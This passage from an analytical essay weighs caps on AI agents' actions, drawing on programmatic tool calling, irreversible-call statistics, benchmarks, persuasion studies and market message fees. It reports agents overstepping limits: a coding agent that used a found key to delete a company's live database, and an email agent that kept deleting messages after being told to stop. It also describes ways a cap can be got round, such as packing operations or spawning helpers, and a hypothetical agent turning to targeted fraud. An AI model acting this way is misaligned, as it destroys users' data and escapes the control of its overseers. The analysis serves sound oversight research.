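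Anthropic measured its own product, and its figures cover tokens and passes through the model. The program still looks up 20 people's expenses, so the figures don't show that the agent needs fewer actions. But those lookups would now count as one or two turns instead of 20 or more, so the same cap on turns permits much more work.

A limit on requests to the model can also leave room for many actions. When a model runs commands on a computer that Anthropic provides, Anthropic carries them all out within one request, unless the model also calls a tool that runs on the customer's side.

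An agent can also use one action to start another agent. Suppose each agent may take ten actions, and the first uses all ten to start helpers. The ten helpers can take 100 actions between them. If they use those to start more helpers, the next generation can take 1,000. A cap of ten shared by all the agents prevents this, because starting a helper uses one of the ten actions and adds none.

On some blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain, one transaction can run a program with many steps. The program might borrow money, exchange it on several markets and repay the lender. Either every step takes effect or none does, so a failed attempt costs little more than a fee. A system that counts transactions would count all of this as one action. Limiting the agent's own funds may not help much either, because the agent can trade with borrowed money and return it before the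 transaction ends. However, the network charges for computation and limits how much of it one transaction can use.

### Counting inside the program

Two of Osogami's suggestions could deal with packing: counting only designated actions, and counting across a graph of linked actions.

The office agent's program for settling 66 bills performs 198 operations, three for each bill. If the company counts only payments and emails, the total is 132. Whether the company's software can detect these actions depends on how the program connects to the bank and the mail server.

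| What the company counts | Program uses the company's tools | Program connects directly |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the model | 2 | 2 |
| Calls to the tool that runs programs | 1 | 1 |
| The program's requests to the company's tools | 198 | 0 |
| Payments and emails among those requests | 132 | 0 |
| Payments that reach the bank | 66 | 66 |

The middle column describes programmatic tool calling as Anthropic designed it. The program pauses whenever it calls one of the developer's tools, and the developer's software receives a separate request, labelled with the program that sent it. Counting designated actions works well here because the software can refuse the eleventh payment or email.

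The last column describes a program that has its own internet connection and a password for the bank. The program never calls the company's payment tool, so counting calls to that tool has no effect. The company could instead count calls to the tool that runs programs, but all 66 payments would then count as one call. Osogami's standard for deployment would exclude such an agent and many of today's coding agents.

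Packing many operations into one action also weakens his argument that one more action adds only a little danger. If each action can run a program with up to 10,000 operations, raising the limit from 1,000 actions to 1,001 allows as many as 10,000 more operations.

Osogami's graph can make each counted step small again if it includes every operation inside a program, and everything that helpers do, as separate points. He wrote about graphs of cooperating agents, but the same method applies to a program. The operations have to be counted while the program runs, because no general method can determine from a program's text how many times its loops will repeat.

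Two graphs of the same size can leave people very different amounts of time to react. If an agent makes 66 payments one after another, someone may notice a problem after the third. If it makes them in parallel, the way expense lookups run in Anthropic's example, all 66 may go out within a second. Osogami's measure of size is the same in both cases, so the company would also need a rate limit.

Stopping a program at the limit can itself cause problems. A program that deletes old customer records and then writes new ones might reach the limit between the two steps and leave the company with neither. The software enforcing the limit could require a list of operations before the program starts and reject the whole job if the list is too long. That works for 66 known invoices, but not for a program that chooses its operations as it runs.

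Anthropic's design allows a simpler compromise, because a developer has to mark each tool that programs may call. The company could let programs open invoices and add up totals but require the agent to request each payment separately. This would keep much of the saving, since most of the text comes from reading invoices, and every payment the agent makes with the payment tool would count toward a cap on payments.

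### Permissions and irreversible actions

Even an action that performs only one operation can do great damage if the agent has broad permissions. The best data on how often agents take serious actions still comes from Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8 percent of which appeared irreversible.

If 50 of the calls were drawn at random, the chance of at least one being irreversible would be 1 − 0.992^50, or 33 percent. The table compares random draws with an agent that is trying to take an irreversible action and can do so without further preparation.

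| Number of calls | Random calls include an irreversible one | Agent that seeks one can take it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | Yes |
| 10 | 7.7% | Yes |
| 50 | 33% | Yes |
| 200 | 80% | Yes |

A cap therefore greatly reduces irreversible actions that happen by chance, but it gives no protection against one that the agent seeks out. The study can't show which column describes a given agent, because it covers only what agents did, not what else they could have done.

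The percentages for random calls don't carry over directly to a real task of 50 calls, because irreversible calls may cluster in certain tasks. If every task took 50 calls, the average task would contain 0.4 irreversible calls. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible call would be 40 percent if no task had more than one, but only 0.8 percent if all the irreversible calls came from tasks made up entirely of such calls.

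Sampling by call also gives long tasks more weight. Suppose a coding agent makes 190 calls, none of them irreversible, and a customer service agent makes ten calls, two of which send emails that it can't take back. Then 1 percent of the calls are irreversible, but half of the tasks include an irreversible call.

The labels also have limits, because privacy rules kept the researchers from manually inspecting the data Claude had classified. All the traffic came from one provider's models, between late 2025 and early 2026. Some calls came from tests in which nothing real was at stake, and the researchers believe that many of the riskiest groups of calls were security evaluations. The group with the highest average risk, 6.0 out of ten, involved planting hidden code to steal access keys. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6.

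The label "irreversible" also doesn't indicate how large an action's effects are, since it can apply to both an email that confirms a meeting and a command that destroys a company's records.

Anthropic found that about 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share with human involvement is probably lower, because Claude tended to overestimate it. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Oversight may therefore be weakest on the tasks where agents can do the most.

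### A database that one call deleted

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the agent's behaviour in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it a day later, while he still feared the data was permanently lost.

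The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when mismatched login details stopped it. Crane says the agent decided by itself to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

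Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses, and says he didn't know it could also delete data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data in two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete.

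Railway disputes two of Crane's claims. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane also wrote that customers couldn't restrict what a key could do. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, including keys for a single project, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. On either account, a key meant for web addresses could destroy a business's records.

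Even a cap of one action would have allowed the deletion itself. A very tight cap might have stopped the agent earlier, while it was searching for the key, but it would probably have stopped the routine job too.

Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit or "cooldown" for destructive operations. A rate limit alone would have allowed the first deletion, which was enough to do the damage. A cooldown that delays the effect is much more useful. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them through its website, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. It now applies the delay to both. The agent can still take as many actions, but one deletion can do less harm because a person who notices within two days can undo it.

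A key with narrower permissions would also have helped. If the agent had found only a key for the staging environment, it could have sent the same request without touching the live database.

Whether an action can be undone thus depends on the system around it. Others have fared worse than PocketOS. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

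The PocketOS case supports the critics' premise that a single action can have a far larger effect than the ones around it. But it weakens their assumption that a capable agent can tell beforehand which actions matter, because this agent apparently misjudged the most important one it took. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the fact may not describe how it reached its decision, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent was aiming for a large effect.

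This kind of mistake can also affect Anthropic's labels. If Claude had judged the deletion from the same information the agent had, it might have classified the deletion as a harmless change to a test system.

A cap offers some protection against blunders. If one irreversible call in 1,000 were as serious as the loss of a company's database, then at Anthropic's rate of 0.8 percent irreversible calls, one call in 125,000 would be that serious. An office agent that takes 200 actions a day would take 125,000 in less than two years, and one that takes ten a day would need about 34 years. But the cap lowers the risk by making the agent do less work. If each bill still takes three actions, the risk per bill is the same.

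### An inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a different kind of accident with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had connected it to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation and describes the screenshot she posted. The agent had worked well on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long session to make room for new text. Yue says the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction.

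It then began deleting emails. Yue sent messages telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she ended the agent's processes there after it had deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Both reports rely on what Yue posted.

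A cap could have limited this loss, since the damage came from repeated deletions. Yue noticed the problem quickly, but it took her several minutes to stop the agent. A limit on deletions in the email service would have worked at once, without the agent's cooperation or any action by Yue.

A cap of ten deleted emails would have saved nearly all the messages, but a cap of ten commands might have saved very few. Willison's description includes a command to put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list of emails to keep, and a comment about looping until nothing old was left. One such command could cover hundreds of messages.

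The accident also bears on Osogami's plan to extend agents' limits based on past experience. Yue told a commenter on X that the workflow had succeeded on her practice inbox for weeks. But the larger inbox filled the agent's memory and removed the instruction that had kept the job safe. Safe short runs can't reveal a fault that appears only in longer ones. That is a reason to keep runs short, and to doubt that a run slightly longer than the tested ones will be only slightly more dangerous.

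A strict cap on deletions would be a nuisance to people who want their inboxes cleared. In *Clean up promotional emails*, an Anthropic example for customers, Claude sorts through an inbox and asks whether to delete 847 emails. With a cap of ten deletions a day, the job would take 85 days. The company could instead let an agent delete ten emails by itself and require approval for any more, which fits Osogami's suggestion that an agent consult a human when it reaches its limit. The person's answer then becomes a packed action too, because one "yes" authorises 847 deletions, and it protects the inbox only if the person looks at the list first.

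### Many weak emails or one strong one

Neither accident shows that an agent could plan one decisive email. Fraud shows more clearly what such an email would need, because some frauds depend on sending huge numbers of messages and others on reaching a particular person.

Suppose one fraudster advertises a fake product by email and makes one $50 sale per million emails. Another poses as a supplier and emails employees who can pay invoices, and one in 50 of them sends $50,000. With these invented figures, the first fraudster makes an average of $0.00005 per email and the second makes $1,000, which is 20 million times as much.

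With a cap of ten emails a day, the first fraudster would wait an average of 274 years for a sale, while the second would still make an average of $10,000 a day. Even if targeted emails succeeded only once in 50,000 attempts, each would bring in $1 on average, 20,000 times as much as a mass email. The cap would therefore give an agent that had been sending mass emails a strong reason to switch to targeted ones.

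The comparison leaves out the work that targeted fraud requires. The sender has to learn who pays the bills and which supplier to imitate, and the employee may write back with questions. If each attempt takes ten emails, the second fraudster can make only one attempt a day and earns $1,000 a day on average. A cap that also counted searches and opened files would reduce these earnings further.

Crime statistics can make targeted emails look more powerful than they are. People who have lost money are more likely to report a fraud than people who ignored the message, so the average reported loss mostly reflects successful attempts. In the example, the average loss is $50,000, but an email is worth only a fiftieth of that, or $1,000, and less if each attempt takes several emails. A high average loss also doesn't show that an AI agent could write the messages as well as an experienced criminal.

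Under a cap on messages, one email to a mailing list of 50,000 customers also counts the same as a note to one colleague. The company could count recipients instead, but that wouldn't affect the targeted email, which has only one recipient.

What the targeted email can do depends on its reader's permissions, much as what the PocketOS agent could do depended on a key it found in a file. If an employee can send $50,000 alone, any convincing email to that employee could lead to a $50,000 payment. The same email, whether written by an agent or a criminal, achieves much less if the company requires a second person to phone the supplier before anyone pays into a new account.

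## How well an agent can plan without feedback

The PocketOS agent guessed wrong about what its request would delete, and an agent under a tight cap on its actions has to guess more often. How much performance it loses depends on how well it can predict results it hasn't seen. Mathematicians have calculated the loss for some simple problems. For more realistic problems, there is evidence from tests of AI agents, an experiment on persuasion and changes to stock market fees.

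### How often an agent needs to look at results

Suppose the office agent has to send 10,000 payment reminders and can choose among several wordings to get as many replies as possible. If it reads the replies after every reminder, it can switch to a better wording immediately. Otherwise, it can send a batch, read the replies, and choose the wordings for the next batch. Doctors face the same choice in a clinical trial when they treat patients in groups.

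Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, calculated how much an agent loses by working in batches. They measure the loss as regret, which here means the replies the agent misses because it didn't use the best wording from the start. If it updates after every trial, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(*KT*), where *K* is the number of wordings and *T* is the number of reminders. With *M* batches, apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows in proportion to:

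√*K* × *T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − *M*)))

With one batch the exponent is 1, because the agent sends all the reminders before it learns anything. With more batches, the exponent quickly approaches ½, its value when the agent updates after every reminder. The last column of the table applies the formula to 10,000 reminders.

| Batches | Times the agent can use replies to change its plan | Exponent of *T* | Regret compared with constant updating |
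|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 3 | 0.53 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 4 | 0.52 | 1.2 times |

These ratios leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how quickly the penalty shrinks but not its exact size. The number of batches needed for nearly optimal results grows in proportion to log log *T*, which increases very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, log log *T* is 3.7 for 10,000 reminders and 4.3 for a million.

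To get this result, the agent uses every wording equally often in the first batch, drops any that are clearly worse, and repeats this until the last batch, when it uses only the best remaining one. The early batches are small, so the agent sends few reminders with a bad wording before dropping it. With three batches, the first would end after about 190 reminders and the second after about 2,700. Gao and colleagues also proved that an agent gains very little by adjusting the batch sizes as results come in.

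More updates are worthwhile when one wording is better than the rest by a fixed, clear margin. An agent that updates constantly then finds the best wording early, and its regret grows only in proportion to log *T*. To match that, an agent working in batches needs the number of batches to grow roughly in proportion to log *T* too. For 10,000 reminders, that might mean about ten batches instead of four. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that updating more often than this reduces regret by at most a constant factor.

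These results cover limits on the number of updates, not the number of trials. The agent sends all 10,000 reminders in every row of the table. If each reminder counts as an action, a cap of ten allows only ten trials, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis's lower bound applies however well the agent times its updates. The results support critics of caps only where one counted action can contain thousands of trials, such as when an agent runs them all in one program. The agent could then learn nearly as much from four or five such actions as from 10,000 separate ones.

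### Plans that can't change along the way

In the reminder problem, the agent doesn't know which wording is best. An agent may also know the odds exactly but not how events will turn out. Suppose the office agent schedules a technician who works ten hours a day, and three jobs are waiting:

- a repair worth $600, which is equally likely to take two hours or eight;
- an installation worth $400, which takes eight hours;
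- an inspection worth $200, which takes two hours.

An unfinished job earns nothing. If the agent can wait to see how long the repair takes, it can send the technician to the installation when eight hours remain and to the inspection when only two do, which earns an average of $900 a day. If it has to choose the order of the jobs in the morning, it can earn an average of at most $800, so feedback is worth $100 a day in this example.

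This is a small case of the stochastic knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of known value and uncertain size into a limited space. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) proved in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* that the best fixed order always achieves at least a quarter of the average value of the best plan that adapts to each item's size. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) showed in *Stochastic Knapsack* that in some cases the best fixed order achieves no more than about 73 percent.

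A fixed plan does worse when a single overrun loses everything the agent has gained. Barak and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a drone that collects samples on a single battery and loses them all if the battery runs out. A drone with a fixed plan has to choose its stopping point before it leaves, while one that can check its battery can decide during the flight. In such problems, the best fixed plan is sometimes worth only half as much as the best adaptive one, and they proved only that it is always worth at least 12 percent as much.

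Checking the battery once can recover much of this loss, raising the average value by up to 69 percent over the best fixed plan. If the cap counts observations as actions, an agent would often do well to use one of its few actions on that check. In some cases, though, a fully adaptive plan still achieves at least 18 percent more value than a plan with one check.

An agent that knows the probabilities can therefore do fairly well with little feedback, provided that nothing gets worse between observations. The knapsack problem meets this condition because the knapsack's contents change only when the agent adds an item. In the earlier example of self-amplifying drift, errors kept growing between corrections, so no fixed percentage could limit the loss.

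### Step limits on computer work

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents perform under different action caps. Its 600 computer tasks contain false, outdated or conflicting information left by other agents. For example, one agent reports that a software update succeeded, while a dashboard shows the updated system failing. The agent being tested has to notice the conflict, check the evidence and reverse the update. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

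Every command counted as a step, including opening a file or an image. Most models had 20 steps per round, and the researchers repeated the test with 30 and 40 steps on six models.

| Model | Passed with 20 steps | With 30 | With 40 | Ran out of steps at 20 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
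| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

The cap hardly affected Claude Opus 5, which ran out of steps in three of the 600 rounds. Doubling the cap raised its pass rate by 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps in nearly 90 percent of rounds. Doubling the cap raised its pass rate by 10.0 points, but it still ran out in 44 percent of rounds because it used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands.

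The cap held back Gemini 3.8 Flash, a strong model. Its pass rate more than doubled between 20 steps and 40, then rose only to 30.7 percent with 60. At that cap, it ran out of steps in just 3.3 percent of rounds. Lai and colleagues explain that the model investigates at length before it changes anything, so a tight cap can stop it before it makes the repair. With 20 steps, it scored 7.5 points below the older Gemini 3.7 Flash, but with 60 it scored 3.5 points above the older model's result with 40, which was nearly always enough for that model.

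A better planner doesn't always need fewer actions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate in the main comparison, at 28.7 percent, but averaged 26 steps per round. The researchers ran it only with a cap of 40 steps, so it isn't clear how well it would have done if they had told it the cap was 20. Claude Opus 5 came within two percentage points of it with the same cap of 40, and averaged 11 steps when its cap was 20.

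Most of the difference between these two models came from steps that gathered information, which made up about 74 percent of GPT-6 Astra's steps and about 56 percent of Claude Opus 5's. If we count only steps such as writing files, sending messages and changing settings, GPT-6 Astra took about six per round and Claude Opus 5 about five. The two models would need almost the same allowance under Osogami's proposal to count only actions that affect the outside world.

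More thinking didn't reduce the number of actions either. All ten models tested at low, medium and high reasoning effort made more requests per round at high effort than at low. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 8.8 to 11.9. This is weak evidence against critics who expect thinking to replace actions, because the best models rarely came near the cap and had little reason to save actions.

The caps in this experiment were also loose. The reference solutions, which the researchers used to confirm that each round was solvable, took an average of 10.28 steps, about half the smallest cap of 20. None took fewer than seven, so a cap of six would have ruled out all of them. An agent limited to six steps would have to find a shorter solution or give up, so results at 20 steps can't show how it would perform.

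An agent with enough steps may still be unable to do the work. Claude Opus 5 failed about three-quarters of the rounds. Even the strongest models failed more than 58 percent of the checks on closing actions, such as releasing a shared file for others to use. Extra steps don't help an agent that treats an unfinished task as finished and stops.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Language models are trained on a lot of text about files, error logs and email, which gives them an advantage on tasks that involve these things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI, designed one that removes most of this advantage. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of games played on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions and no stated goal. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a square, then sees what changes. The player has to work out both the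 rules and how to win.

Only moves count as actions, and the player can think for as long as it likes between them, as critics of caps assume an agent can. A player who tries moves at random gets nowhere, since the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. (They made an exception for the easy first levels.)

The score compares the agent's moves with a person's. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers rank those who finish a level by the number of moves they took. The human baseline *h* is the number taken by a player near the middle of this ranking, such as third place out of five. If the agent finishes the level in *a* moves, the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, gives it:

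level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25 percent, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. ARC Prize also stops an agent when it reaches five times the human median number of moves on a level. An agent that finishes just inside that limit scores about 4 percent. Later levels, which combine rules from earlier ones, count for more.

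When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Any finished level earned a score of at least about 4 percent for that level, so the model finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. It failed to solve most levels at all, rather than just solving them more slowly than a person.

Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The second score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software it uses to compare models on equal terms. If GPT-6 Astra had finished every level and been equally efficient on each, its score would mean that it used about 26 percent more moves than the human baseline.

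On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with different software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text it can take into account at once). This suggests that an agent's need for experiments depends heavily on how well it keeps track of what it learned from earlier ones.

These results favour the critics. In about six months, AI agents went from failing most unfamiliar games to learning them with nearly as few moves as people. But some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes that developers, intentionally or not, trained their models on many tasks resembling its two earlier tests. It keeps most of the new games private to make such training harder.

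Practice makes a large difference. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. The program doesn't need to learn from the results of its actions, because people have already explored the games and each game responds the same way every time. In another test, on a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with software that researchers had built for a few of the public games. On a different game, it scored 0.0 percent with or without that software.

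A cap therefore restricts the first agent in an unfamiliar system more than it restricts later agents, if the first one leaves good notes. For similar reasons, ARC Prize warns that scores on the public games aren't a valid measure of progress. Outside researchers often have no other games to use, and both *VISTA* and *Schema* (2026) rely on the public set.

The scoring also doesn't show how an agent would perform under a cap far below the number of moves people need. An agent gets the maximum score for a level by using only 7 percent fewer moves than the human baseline, so one that needed a fifth as many would score the same. *VISTA* also reports the total number of moves, partly to tell such runs apart. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses a similar score for mazes, which has the same limitation because it gives full marks to any agent that uses up to 70 percent of its step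 limit.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in the games than in an office. Nothing changes until the player moves, so errors don't grow while it thinks, and in some games it can undo a move. The test shows how well an agent learns from a few experiments, but not how well it could keep a customer or outbid a rival with only a few actions.

Neither this test nor the one by Lai and colleagues gave agents a harmful goal under a tight cap. A direct test could put an agent in a simulated company, tell it that it had 5, 10 or 50 actions, and record how often it broke the rules and how much damage it did. This would provide the missing number in Bouke's formula, the chance that each attempt goes out of bounds under a given cap.

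### One message or a conversation

An agent that can send only one email has to guess the reader's objections, but in a conversation it can find out what they are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much difference this makes. Participants rated their agreement with statements about British political issues before and after either discussing the issue with an AI model or reading a 200-word persuasive message from one.

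With GPT-4o, a conversation moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a single message did, making it 41 percent more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that the message moved opinions by about seven points and the conversation by a little over ten, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

An agent with few actions loses fairly little by sending a single message instead of holding a conversation. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. If the AI sent one message per turn, an agent with seven messages could either move one person by about ten points or message seven people once and move each by about seven points, for a total of about 49. Under a cap on messages, an agent trying to influence as many people as possible would therefore do better to send single messages. A conversation would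 still be better if the agent's plan depended on one particular manager agreeing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, and they gave people more arguments. A longer message might have closed part of the gap without any feedback.

The loss could also be larger outside an experiment. The participants were paid to take part and only had to report an opinion. A manager who receives an unexpected request for $50,000 may ignore it or ask a question, and an agent with no emails left can't answer. Both models are much older than the ones in the tests described above, and newer models might gain either more or less from a conversation.

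### Charging traders for each message

Automated traders provide evidence from a setting where other people respond quickly to every mistake. Many are market makers, which offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the prices is called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, and then good news makes the share worth $10.10. Unless the market maker changes its offer in time, other traders will buy from it at $10.02, and it will lose eight cents a share.

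Market makers therefore constantly send messages to update their prices. On 1 April 2012, the regulator that monitored Canada's stock markets began charging for each message as well as each trade. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of messages fell by about 30 percent between March and April, and that spreads rose by 9 percent.

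Their explanation is that market makers widened their spreads because they updated their prices less often and so ran a greater risk of trading at an outdated price. Consistent with this, in the five minutes after a trade, prices moved further against the traders whose standing offers had been accepted. The programs could calculate without limit between messages, but they couldn't use calculation to predict the next piece of news.

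The size of the effect is less certain. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), another version of the study, reports that spreads rose by 13 percent and ordinary investors paid 9 percent more. The 2013 version found no significant change in what ordinary investors paid when they accepted someone else's price, although large institutions paid more.

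The fee was tiny, at about $0.00022 per message, so 70 messages cost about 1.5 cents. By comparison, the exchange paid a trader about 62 cents when someone accepted a typical offer of 200 shares. But traders didn't know the rate in advance, because it depended on how many messages everyone sent that month, and some may have sent fewer messages than they would have if they had known it. A fee is also less restrictive than a cap, since a trader can still pay to send an urgent message.

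Oslo's stock exchange introduced a fee in September 2012, with very different results. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) found in *Throttling hyperactive robots* that traders sent fewer orders for each trade they made. But spreads, price volatility and the quantity of shares on offer at the best prices hardly changed.

The Oslo exchange charged only traders who sent more than 70 orders per trade over a month. The TRADE's *Norwegian bourse seeks to limit order cancellations* reported that the exchange would mainly count orders that traders cancelled or changed within one second, and would exempt changes that narrowed the spread or increased the number of shares on offer. The rule thus discouraged bursts of orders that nobody had time to trade on, but left market makers free to post better prices.

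Jørgensen and colleagues think this design probably explains the difference from Canada, where every message cost money. They also point to Italy, which charged traders who sent more than 100 orders per trade and where spreads rose by 15 percent. Italy had a free allowance too, so the allowance alone can't explain Oslo's better result. Unlike Oslo, though, Italy calculated the ratio daily instead of monthly and didn't exempt long-lasting orders or orders that improved the price.

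Three markets are too few to show which feature mattered most. Oslo also shortened its trading day by an hour in the same month, which makes the effect of its fee harder to isolate. Still, the comparison suggests that a limit on messages can do little harm if it exempts useful messages and lets traders average their activity over a longer period.

The office agent's company could do the same by allowing 300 actions a month instead of ten a day. The agent could then save actions on quiet days and use them when a rival keeps changing its offer. But a malfunctioning agent could use all 300 in one afternoon, unless the company also set a daily limit above ten.
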